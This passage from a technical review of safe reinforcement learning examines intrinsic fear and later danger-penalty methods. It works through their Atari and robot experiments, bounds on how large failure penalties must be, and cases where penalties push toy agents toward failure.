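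The comparison with the plain DQN doesn't separate the effects of intrinsic fear's two changes, which are adding a fear model and subtracting λ when the episode ends. In Adventure Seeker, a fall from 0.99 has a target of 0.99 − 40 = −39.01 for the fear agent. For the plain DQN the target is 0.99, so its only loss is the reward it would have earned later. A DQN with the same penalty for falling but no fear model would show how much each change contributed, but the researchers don't report one. Saunders and colleagues found that large penalties alone did not stop catastrophes in Pong, so a penalty for falling probably wouldn't have been enough here either, although they used a different algorithm and a different game.

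The toy tasks were meant to represent a more general problem, in which reward rises up to the point of disaster. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, and so learns to press harder and at a steeper angle. A vehicle that gets more reward for going faster is similar. Both involve many more variables than a player on a hill, though, and the fear model would have to recognise danger in camera images or other complex data, which the Atari games were a step towards.

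### Three Atari games

In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine, shoots at fish and has to surface for oxygen. In Asteroids, it pilots a spaceship through drifting rocks. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road. The researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In all three games, the agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the DQN.

In Seaquest, the fear agents scored much higher than the DQN but lost lives at about the same rate, which is an odd result for a safety method. They seemed to have fewer catastrophes early in training and then to shift to a style of play that accepted more of them for a higher score. Lipton and colleagues say this interaction between the reward and the penalty needs further study.

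The size of the penalty may explain it. With λ = 0.5, five states in a row with the maximum danger score would subtract only 2.5 in total. If each fish was worth 1, as it would be under the reward clipping Mnih and colleagues used for the original DQN, three extra fish would outweigh the penalty before a death. The agent would also lose any reward it could have earned with that life, but in a game with several lives this isn't always much. The penalty could still have improved the score by discouraging pointless risks while leaving profitable ones worthwhile. On this reading, the fear model may have worked as intended, but the fear factor was too small to make the agent safe.

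Freeway has the opposite problem, because its dramatic improvement may have little to do with safety. The chicken scores only when it reaches the other side, which an agent moving at random hardly ever manages. The plain DQN earned no reward in the few thousand episodes it had, so it had nothing to learn from. The fear agent got feedback every time a car came close, so it could start learning about the traffic before its first successful crossing. Lipton and colleagues themselves attribute the rapid improvement to reward shaping, which means adding rewards or penalties to guide learning.

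A DQN with a small bonus for each lane it crosses, or with a curiosity bonus, might have done as well in Freeway as the fear agent. Comparing the fear agent with either would show whether predicting danger matters in this game or whether any frequent feedback is enough. The published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides no evidence about forgetting, because the DQN never learned a good policy that it could have lost.

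In Asteroids, the fear agents also improved on the DQN by a wide margin. This is the best of the three results for intrinsic fear, because the DQN could earn some reward and the trade-off seen in Seaquest didn't appear. But a ship that survives longer has more time to shoot, so the higher score and better survival aren't fully independent findings.

Lost lives are also a weak stand-in for real catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody minds if an Atari agent dies millions of times during training, and that an outcome is a catastrophe only if the researchers call it one. A good Seaquest policy may well take risks that lead to lost lives, which would conflict with intrinsic fear's assumption that an optimal policy rarely goes near a catastrophe.

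The Atari results average only three runs per game and, like the Cart-Pole results, appear mainly as plots. Three runs are few for a method whose early Cart-Pole trials ranged from a few hundred catastrophes to many more. The researchers chose the fear radius k and the fear factor λ separately for different kinds of task, and they don't show how the results change with λ. A designer facing a new task would learn from these experiments that the radius must allow time to escape, but would have only two example values of λ, 40 and 0.5.

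### Related experiments since 2018

Later researchers have mostly tested parts of the method in new settings instead of repeating the original experiments. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) trained a catastrophe classifier alongside a DQN in small grid worlds with lava, but used it to block actions instead of penalising them. The agents visited the lava less often than the plain DQN in grids they hadn't seen. They also reached the goal less often than the DQN once there were more than 100 training grids.

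Sanchez kept the penalty but changed where the danger records come from. The agent receives a few short image sequences showing dangerous behaviour, each with a value attached, instead of learning from its own accidents. A memory network compares the agent's recent frames with these examples, and the penalty depends on how closely they match. The agent no longer needs to have an accident first, but the sensitivity still has to be right. When the threshold for a fear response was too low, the agent reached its goal less often, much as a fear radius that is too long makes everything look dangerous.

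*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) presents the most direct challenge to the need for a fear model. It compares real mice with reinforcement learning agents that have to avoid a predator. To make the agents more cautious, the researchers first tried prioritised experience replay, a standard method that draws some stored transitions more often than others. This sped up learning but hardly changed the agents' behaviour. The researchers then controlled the share of negative experiences in the training data directly, and the agents performed best at 50%.

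Intrinsic fear uses the same proportion, but here the negative experiences trained the agent itself, with no separate danger predictor. Lipton and colleagues had found no benefit from replaying failures more often, but they don't say how often their agent replayed them, and a small increase might not have been enough, so the two results may be compatible. The newer experiment also ran for only 5,000 steps, with five random seeds. It shows that a fixed share of bad experiences can improve an agent's behaviour early on, but the Sisyphean curse appears later, after the agent has been safe for a long time and is still training.

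## How large the penalty must be and what it costs

Theory is a better guide than the experiments to how large the fear factor should be, although most of it assumes ideal conditions. If the fear model is perfect, with F(s) equal to 1 in every danger state and 0 everywhere else, any remaining problems come from the size and form of the penalty.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward can change which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an early attempt to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

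Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward doesn't change which policies are optimal if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. This method is called *potential-based reward shaping*. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3, so a path that returns to its starting state adds nothing in total.

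The proof is short. The correct Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can make the best policy worse, unless the designer knows more about the task.

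The fear penalty, −λF(s′), is not potential-based, so it can change the best policy. Suppose the robot vacuum goes from the hall onto a dangerous landing and back, with γ = 1. A potential-based reward adds up to zero over the round trip, whatever the potentials are, but the fear penalty adds up to −λ. If the dust on the landing is worth 1, the robot should collect it when λ = 0.5 and leave it when λ = 2.

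*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives methods for converting any intrinsic reward into potential-based form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), these methods subtract all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated at the last step of an episode. With a fear penalty, the robot would lose λ for each step on the landing and regain the total at the end, even if the episode ended with a fall down the stairs. The conversion restores whatever policy the original reward favours, so it helps only if that policy is already safe.

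Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as adding each state's potential to its initial Q-values and training without shaping. Later experience can override the effect of these starting values, whereas a fear penalty permanently changes the values the agent is learning.

### A limit on the lost reward

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty costs little if the best policy rarely enters danger states. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, and let ε(π) be the share of steps that π spends in danger states. (If γ is below 1, earlier steps count for more in both.) With a perfect fear model, the average reward after the penalty is η(π) − λε(π). Let π\* be the best policy without the penalty and π̃ the best policy with it. The theorem states that if π\* spends at most a share ε of its steps in danger, then

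η(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε

The proof has three steps:

1. With the penalty, π\* earns η(π\*) − λε(π\*), which is at least η(π\*) − λε.
2. With the penalty, π̃ earns at least as much as π\*, because it is the best policy for the penalised task.
3. The penalty only ever subtracts, so π̃ earns at least as much without it as with it.

The second step also shows what happens to the danger. Written out in full, it is

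η(π̃) − λε(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε(π\*)

and rearranging gives

λ [ε(π\*) − ε(π̃)] ≥ η(π\*) − η(π̃)

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher average reward than π\*. So ε(π̃) ≤ ε(π\*), which means the penalised agent spends no more time in danger than the original optimum. The inequality also shows that λ is the most reward the agent will give up for each unit of danger it avoids. Comparing the best policies for two fear factors in the same way shows that a larger λ never leads to more time in danger.

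The theorem guarantees a loss in average reward of at most λε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is useful only when λε is below 1. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the bound reaches 1 when the best policy is in danger for one step in 40 (ε = 0.025). If it is in danger for only one step in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.04.

When the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, the agent can lose all its reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it keeps crossing a landing between two dusty rooms, and nothing if it stays in one room. Each step on the landing carries a penalty of 40. If the robot spends 2% of its steps there, its average penalised reward is 1 − 40 × 0.02 = 0.2, so crossing is still better than staying. At 3% the average is −0.2, so the best policy is to stay in one room and earn nothing.

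The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. If the original optimal policy spends a fifth of its time in danger, the penalised one may do so too when λ is small compared with the rewards. This may have been the case for the Seaquest agents that scored more but lost just as many lives.

The penalty can reduce the time an agent spends in danger and still make catastrophes more frequent. Suppose the robot must cross the landing once to reach a room where it will earn 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. It can cross carefully in four steps with no risk, or rush across in one step with a 5% chance of falling. Without the penalty, crossing carefully is worth about 96 and rushing about 94. With λ = 40, crossing carefully incurs penalties of about 158 and rushing a little over 40, so the agent rushes. It spends less time in danger but falls more often. Even a perfect fear model doesn't prevent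 this, because a danger state is defined by how near a catastrophe is, regardless of how likely it is.

### Making failure the worse choice

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) instead penalise the failure itself and work out how large the penalty must be when each action has only one possible result. They call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't yet a failure but every sequence of actions leads to one. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in such a state. They assume that failure follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, H is the number of steps it takes to brake to a halt.

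Once the agent fails, it stays in the failed state and receives −C at every step forever. The penalty has to be large enough that an unsafe action is always worse than a safe one. In the best case, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, so its return is at most

[ r_max (1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. In the worst case it earns the minimum reward r_min at every step, for a return of r_min / (1 − γ). The first return is below the second if

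C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Because the agent pays C forever, the total is the same as a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) at the moment of failure. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives these values:

| Failure at most | C per step, γ = 0.99 | Single penalty, γ = 0.99 | Single penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step away | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 steps away | 0.11 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
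| 100 steps away | 1.73 | 173 | about 376,000 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with H because discounting shrinks the penalty at every step between the mistake and the failure. The effect is severe when the agent discounts heavily. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its full size.

These values are sufficient, but a smaller penalty may work. The calculation assumes that the agent always receives the maximum reward on the way to failure and the minimum reward when it stays safe, which is rarely true. It also covers only a penalty for failure itself, so a penalty on a learned risk score needs a separate bound.

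Thomas and colleagues built the formula into an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains partly on experience generated by that model. It recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, with H set to 10. If failure takes 100 steps, this C is far too small. On four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or flipping over, the algorithm matched or beat several other safe-learning methods in reward, with a fraction of their failures. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values reduced failures but slowed learning.

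In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for deterministic systems in general. If failure always occurs within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, some finite penalty makes the best policy safe, and so does any larger one. That policy is also the best of the safe policies. In theory, raising the failure penalty further therefore doesn't reduce task reward, since a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Raising the fear factor can reduce task reward a great deal, because the agent is also penalized for danger states that it could safely cross.

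Their satellite simulation shows how much the required penalty depends on the other rewards. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for settling in the correct orbit and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was 1 for being near the correct altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failing. When the reward instead included deductions for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136, because the deductions made some safe states less attractive than failing.

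Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earlier of two states when one leads inevitably to the other. This is a good argument for predicting danger. If a predictor can recognise when failure becomes unavoidable, the penalty can be applied then, without being discounted over 100 steps, so it can be much smaller.

### When outcomes are random

Both results rely on the agent being able to avoid failure with certainty. Real tasks often leave some risk whatever the agent does. A designer might want to cap that risk at, say, 1%, but a penalty can't reliably enforce such a limit.

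In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can take an action that earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure, which is penalized one step later with a discount factor of γ = 0.1. The designer is willing to accept this action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent's expected return is the same however often it takes the action, so it may settle on 10%, 0% or 100%.

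Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes in an appendix, but its conditions conflict. They treat an action as acceptable if the agent can afterward keep its probability of ever failing below p. Let q be the minimum probability of failing within H steps after an unacceptable action. Their penalty is large enough only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note that q can't be greater than p, and γ^H is less than 1, so no positive penalty meets the condition. The underlying problem is that, if p is 10%, actions with failure probabilities of 9.9% and 10.1% incur almost the same expected penalty, so even a small difference in reward can make the agent choose the action that is over the limit.

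### The minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) instead aims to make the probability of failure as small as possible, whatever that minimum is. It studies tasks without discounting, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state.

A small penalty can make failure the best choice. In one example, the agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step has a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also has a reward of −1, going there gives a return of −1, while reaching the goal gives −2, so the best policy is to fail immediately. The agent prefers the goal only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

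Their formula for a sufficient penalty, the *minmax penalty*, is

R_unsafe = min { R_min, (R_min − R_max) D / C }

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time that any policy can take to finish an episode. (The formula considers only policies that always finish eventually.) C, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely, and is unrelated to the cost C of Thomas and colleagues. It is the smallest difference in that chance between two policies. Pairs of equally safe policies have to be left out, or C would be zero in many ordinary tasks.

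A riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in ordinary reward, and its chance of failure is higher by at least C, so a penalty of (R_max − R_min)D / C cancels the largest possible gain. In the two-step task, D = 2 and C = 1, and the formula gives the correct threshold of −2.

A smaller penalty is sometimes enough to make the best policy safe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that it never is. If the goal is nearer than the hazard and gives more reward, the agent needs no penalty. Their own task is also a counterexample when actions sometimes misfire. If each action has the opposite effect at the start with probability 0.25, and fails on the last step with the same probability, then D = 2 and C = 0.5, and the formula gives −4. Comparing the two actions directly shows that any value below about −2.33 is enough.

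The diameter and controllability are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm uses the agent's value estimates. It tracks the lowest and highest estimates so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty, in effect assuming that C = 1. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with this penalty. The penalty starts at zero and can grow as the agent learns, so the penalty for early failures may be very small.

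The researchers first tested the learned penalty in a small grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. They compared it with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small fixed penalties led to policies that ended episodes early in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced these two problems well. When the researchers made the moves more random, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but failures still increased because the agent started next to the lava.

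A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers added the minmax penalty to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that try to keep collisions within a limit, here set to zero. All three alternatives earned high rewards in short, risky episodes and kept colliding. The minmax version had far fewer collisions but earned less reward, partly because it took wide detours around the hazards.

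This is good evidence that a penalty of 1 was too small for that task. But the main comparison doesn't include plain TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, so it doesn't show whether estimating the penalty works better than choosing a big one. The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad, so a robot trained with it would be as careful to avoid breaking a vase as to avoid hurting a child.

### Ending an episode to escape penalties

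The two-step task shows why per-step penalties are risky when failure ends an episode: an agent can stop losing reward by failing. Intrinsic fear itself adds such penalties, because it subtracts reward in each danger state but subtracts λ only once for the catastrophe.

In Adventure Seeker, for example, suppose the player is one move from the edge and must pass through four more danger states to get back to safety. With λ = 40 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties from a perfect fear model total about 158 for the retreat. All the rewards the player could collect afterwards are worth at most 100, so retreating has a value of −58 at best. Jumping off the edge gives about 1 − 40 = −39, so it is the best choice.

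Lipton and colleagues didn't report this behaviour. Their agents started near the middle of the hill and could turn back before reaching the danger zone, and their fear model didn't always give the maximum score. An agent can't turn back in time if random noise or another car pushes it deep into the danger zone.

The agent would have no incentive to jump if the penalty for the catastrophe were larger than what it loses by escaping. Thomas and colleagues achieve this by applying a penalty of C at every step forever after a failure, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode. But their bound on C also depends on the minimum reward in safe states, which a fear penalty of 40 lowers from 0 to −40. For failures up to 10 steps away, the equivalent single penalty would have to rise from 10.6 to about 4,400. The higher figure is pessimistic because it assumes that an agent that avoids failure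 still receives the fear penalty forever.

Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make training unstable. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, in which lowering the value of a failure can also lower the values of nearby safe states. They suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theory allows any larger one.

### Gambling near ruin

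No penalty can make an agent avoid a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studied the best policy for this situation. The agent's state is a number, such as the money it has left, and ruin occurs at zero. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the number by a fixed amount, and a gamble.

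In one example, an agent chooses between a safe action that always loses 16 and a gamble that wins 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty for ruin is 100,000. Although the safe action loses less on average, the best policy is to gamble when the agent has 16 or less.

The agent prefers the gamble because later penalties are discounted. With 16 left, the safe action leads to ruin on the next step, for a discounted penalty of 95,000. The gamble has a 60% chance of the same result. If the agent wins, it has 46 and can survive for at least two more steps before ruin, which reduces the discounted penalty to about 81,000. The average discounted penalty from gambling is about 90,000. Making the penalty ten times larger would increase the advantage of gambling, because it would increase the value of delay.

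Chen tested 69 settings in which both actions lose on average, and the best policy gambled near ruin in every one. When both actions gained on average, the best policy avoided the gamble near ruin. In one such setting, it played safe in the 30 states nearest ruin, where losing the gamble would have meant ruin, even though the gamble gained about 5 on average and the safe action only 1. Tabular Q-learning learned both patterns from experience. The same agent with the same kind of penalty can therefore be cautious or reckless near a catastrophe, depending on whether it has a realistic way to escape.

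## Other ways to learn a danger signal

A penalty of any size works only if the danger predictor gives high scores to the right situations. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues learns from the agent's own catastrophes and scores only the state, not the action the agent takes there. Some later predictors score the action as well as the state. Others learn from demonstrations, human stress responses or near misses, so the agent doesn't need to experience a catastrophe first.

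| Method | Source of the labels | What the signal measures | Must the agent fail first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive risk prediction | The agent's failed runs, compared with all its runs | Probability that an action leads to failure | Yes, unless the designer supplies unsafe examples |
| Memory-driven intrinsic cost (MICE) | Costs charged by the environment | Similarity to recent costly states | Yes, unless recorded data are available |
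| Fear conditioning from examples | Short image sequences prepared in advance | Similarity to a dangerous approach | No |
| Pulse-based reward | The pulse of human drivers | The stress a driver would feel | No |
| Fear-regularised driving (SAGE) | Safety costs, such as collisions or near misses | Predicted cost plus model uncertainty | Not if near misses carry a cost |

### Contrastive risk prediction

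Labeling an action as safe is harder than labeling one that led to a fall as dangerous, because a run that has gone well so far may still end badly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) avoid the "safe" label by using a classifier that compares state-action pairs (s, a) from failed runs with pairs from all runs.

Let y = 1 mean that a run ends in failure. The classifier's ideal output is

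F(s, a) = p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) / [ p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) + p(s, a) ]

and Bayes' theorem converts this into the risk:

p(y = 1 | s, a) = F(s, a) / (1 − F(s, a))

Suppose the robot vacuum has moved forward from the landing 1,000 times, and 300 of those moves were on runs that ended in a fall. The classifier's data include this step 300 times among the failed runs and 1,000 times among all runs, so F is 300/1,300, or about 0.23. The formula then gives a risk of 0.3, which is the correct proportion. Because all runs include the failed ones, F should never exceed 0.5, and Zhang and Guo limit the output to that range.

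The result is a true probability only if steps from failed runs are as common in the training batches as they are among all steps, which the published pseudocode doesn't specify. If they made up half of each batch but only 5% of all steps, a step with a real risk of 3% would get a score of about 37%. Intrinsic fear has a similar distortion because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer. If 1% of the stored states are danger states, a state that leads to catastrophe 1% of the time will get a score of 50%.

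More importantly, the pseudocode stores only the last step before each failure as a positive example, whereas the derivation requires every step of a failed run. With only last steps as positive examples, the classifier estimates the chance that the next move is fatal, so it gives much less warning.

The algorithm subtracts λ times the predicted risk from the reward at every step, and it ends the episode if the predicted risk of the next action is above a threshold η, which was 0.9 in the experiments. Stopping early prevents some failures during training, but the agent never takes the action that triggered the alarm, so it can't discover that the alarm was false. Outside a simulator, it may also be impossible to stop in time, since a robot that is 90% likely to fall may already be off balance.

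### How large the risk penalty must be

Zhang and Guo derive a lower limit on λ. Suppose a run fails after H steps, and its risk rises above η after T steps. Their condition is

λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / [ η γ^T (1 − γ^(H−T)) ]

The proof compares the best possible failed run with the worst possible safe run of the same length. The failed run receives the maximum reward at every step and a penalty of λη on each of its last H − T steps. The safe run receives the minimum reward and no penalty. The condition makes the safe run the better choice.

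To estimate T, Zhang and Guo assume that the risk rises linearly from its starting value p₀ to 1 at failure. This gives T = H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀), rounded down. With p₀ = 0 and η = 0.9, a run that fails at step 100 becomes risky at step 90. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must then be above 11.6 for a failure at step 10, 18.2 at step 100 and about 14,900 at step 1,000. The algorithm raises λ whenever a new failure requires a higher value, so a single late failure could make the penalty hundreds of times larger for the rest of training. Thomas and colleagues' bound avoids this because its H counts only the steps after failure becomes unavoidable.

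In many accidents, the risk does not rise in a straight line. A robot may walk steadily for 99 steps and then trip. If the risk rises above 0.9 only at the last step, T is 99 instead of 90, and the same formula requires λ to be above 190 instead of 18.

The proof also assumes that safe runs are never penalised by mistake. In practice, the algorithm subtracts λ times the predicted risk at every step, and a classifier rarely outputs exactly zero. Suppose a failed run has a predicted risk of 0 for 90 steps and 0.9 for the last 10. If a safe run has a constant predicted risk of 0.03, λ must be above 40 instead of 18. At a constant 0.055, the two runs have the same total penalty, because discounting shrinks the failed run's later penalties. No value of λ is then large enough, because raising it increases both penalties equally.

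The method tolerates the fewest false alarms, and its guarantee is weakest, when failures are sudden, because the penalty has the least time to take effect. If the predicted risk rises steadily, the failed run is penalized throughout, and a safe run could have a constant score of about 0.41 before it was penalized as much. If the risk appears only at the last of 100 steps, the limit is about 0.005.

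The comparison also leaves out any rewards that come after the failed run ends. If the safe run continues and its later rewards are negative, failing early can still give the higher total reward, as in the two-step task of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

Zhang and Guo tested the method on the four simulated robots that Thomas and colleagues had used, where falling over counts as a failure. They trained SAC with the risk predictor for a million steps, with three runs per robot. The method achieved high returns with few falls. It did slightly worse than Thomas and colleagues' algorithm on two robots, where it needed more unsafe examples at the start, and better on the other two. Two older methods that penalise safety violations had much lower returns and more falls.

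These results suggest that a risk classifier can do about as well as a learned model of the environment. However, the researchers didn't test the penalty and early stopping separately. The robot may have avoided some falls only because the simulation stopped before it hit the ground, not because it learned to stay upright.

### Why cost estimates come out too low

Many safety methods use *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward and must keep the total cost below a limit. The agent learns a cost value function, which works like Q but adds up future costs instead of rewards. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these estimates tend to be too low, which makes dangerous states look safer than they are.

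The reason is that an agent over its limit looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low:

| Estimate for action A | Estimate for action B | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is 9 on average. With four such actions, the lowest is 8.25 on average. The agent uses this minimum in the target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. The DQN has the opposite problem with rewards, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

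To check whether this happens in practice, Gao and colleagues trained agents with two standard constrained methods. The predicted costs were consistently lower than the average costs over 1,000 episodes. This agrees with their explanation but doesn't prove it. Both methods adjust the policy gradually instead of picking the minimum directly, so the effect has to arise as the policy drifts towards actions whose costs are underestimated. Estimates would also be too low if they lagged behind a policy that was becoming riskier.

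### A memory of costly states

Their remedy, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), charges the agent extra for states that resemble ones where it recently incurred a cost. It stores those states in a compressed form. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates the intrinsic cost

c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) )

where l is the distance to a stored state, ξ = 0.001, and the sum covers the ten neighbours. A stored state identical to the new one adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of 0.1 adds about 0.09, and one at a distance of 1 adds only 0.001. If all ten neighbours are at a distance of 0.1, the intrinsic cost is about 0.95. If only one is that close and the others are far away, it is about 0.3. The charge therefore grows with the number of bad experiences nearby. MICE rescales this number, multiplies it by a weight β and adds it to the cost in the target.

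The danger score comes from a fixed formula, so there is no trained classifier that could forget. But the formula can't learn which features of a state matter. If the robot vacuum fell down the stairs with a full battery, the formula treats the same spot with a low battery as less similar to that fall, even though the battery level doesn't affect the danger.

Intrinsic fear keeps its danger states permanently, whereas MICE keeps only unsafe states from the previous version of the policy. MICE therefore avoids penalising an agent for accidents it had when it was less skilled. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that the stored states remain relevant. However, if a policy has no accidents, MICE has no unsafe states to store, and the same lack of data leads to the Sisyphean curse.

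The weight β also fades during training. It rises when the cost estimates are too low and falls when they are too high, but at the nth update the algorithm multiplies it by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.01 by the 500th update. This fading allows Gao and colleagues to prove that the estimates converge to the true costs, at least when the agent stores them in a table. They suggest that the memory also reduces catastrophic forgetting, but they didn't test this. Since the extra cost fades and the memory may empty, MICE probably offers little protection against a relapse late in training.

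The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots had to run without going too fast. In each, the agent had to keep its cost per episode below 25. Because this limit allows some unsafe behaviour, the memory may never have emptied. Over ten million steps, with six runs per method, MICE broke the limit less than four other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training.

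Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant and found that it matters where the extra cost is applied. With constants of 3, 5 and 15, the agents earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The researchers also tried a standard correction for noisy estimates, training two cost networks and using the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. MICE's estimates were closer to the true costs, and its agents kept to the limit better.

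### Fear learned from examples

Sanchez's memory network learns from prepared examples, whereas contrastive risk prediction and MICE normally need the agent to enter dangerous states first. Its task is Farama's *Sidewalk*, a simulated pavement beside a road, where the agent sees camera images and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Reaching an object earns a reward between 0.8 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. Stepping into the road ends the episode without any reward or penalty. An agent that has never reached the object gets no reward whether or not it enters the road, so the task reward doesn't teach it to stay out.

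The examples are 38 dangerous sequences, in which the agent approaches the road, and 38 harmless ones, in which it moves in other directions. Each sequence is three steps long. The memory network learns to tell the two kinds apart, then estimates from the agent's last three images how likely the agent is to be repeating the dangerous behaviour. If this probability is above the fear threshold, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the probability. The network's training finishes before the agent's begins, so a long safe period can't make the network forget the danger.

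Sanchez trained agents with PPO for 1,000 episodes of up to 150 steps and averaged the results over five runs:

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear based on single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Fear threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Fear threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Fear threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

At the low and middle thresholds, agents survived longer than the plain PPO agent. The plain agent received no information about the danger, so the improvement probably came from the examples. At the 0.95 threshold, the agent reacted only to very close matches and survived slightly less time than the plain agent.

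Using three images instead of one made a large difference. The single-image version penalised the agent almost constantly, even when it was walking safely beside the road. Its episodes were about half as long as with plain PPO, because entering the road was the quickest way to stop the penalties.

None of the agents learned the task. Since a success earns at least 0.8, an average of 0.001 means the agent reached the object about once in 1,000 episodes. An earlier method that used an expert's policy averaged 0.769. Rewards were equally close to zero at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.95, which doesn't support Sanchez's conclusion that a low threshold makes the agent too timid to find the goal. An agent could survive for all 150 steps by turning on the spot, so long episodes alone don't show that it had learned to walk safely.

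The agents still entered the road during training. Even at a threshold of 0.60, at least about a tenth of episodes must have ended there to bring the average down to 135 steps. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a few dozen examples can make fatal accidents less frequent, but it doesn't show that an agent can avoid a fatal state without ever visiting it. *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a car-racing game and to examples of desirable behaviour, and again found longer episodes. The examples can come from another agent, and the learner doesn't need access to that agent's policy or rewards.

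### A reward trained on human pulses

People often react to danger before anything goes wrong. Fear diverts blood away from the fingers, which weakens the pulse there. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) used this response to train a reward for a simulated car. Four experienced drivers each drove through a maze in a simulator for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. In one recording, the pulse began to weaken before the driver hit a wall.

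A neural network learned to predict the strength of a driver's pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead. Its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on the last quarter of each drive, which the researchers kept for testing. The error of random guesses was about 0.2 higher. The network predicted a weak pulse near walls and in tight turns, including when the driver didn't crash.

McDuff and Kapoor combined the prediction with the task reward:

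total reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength

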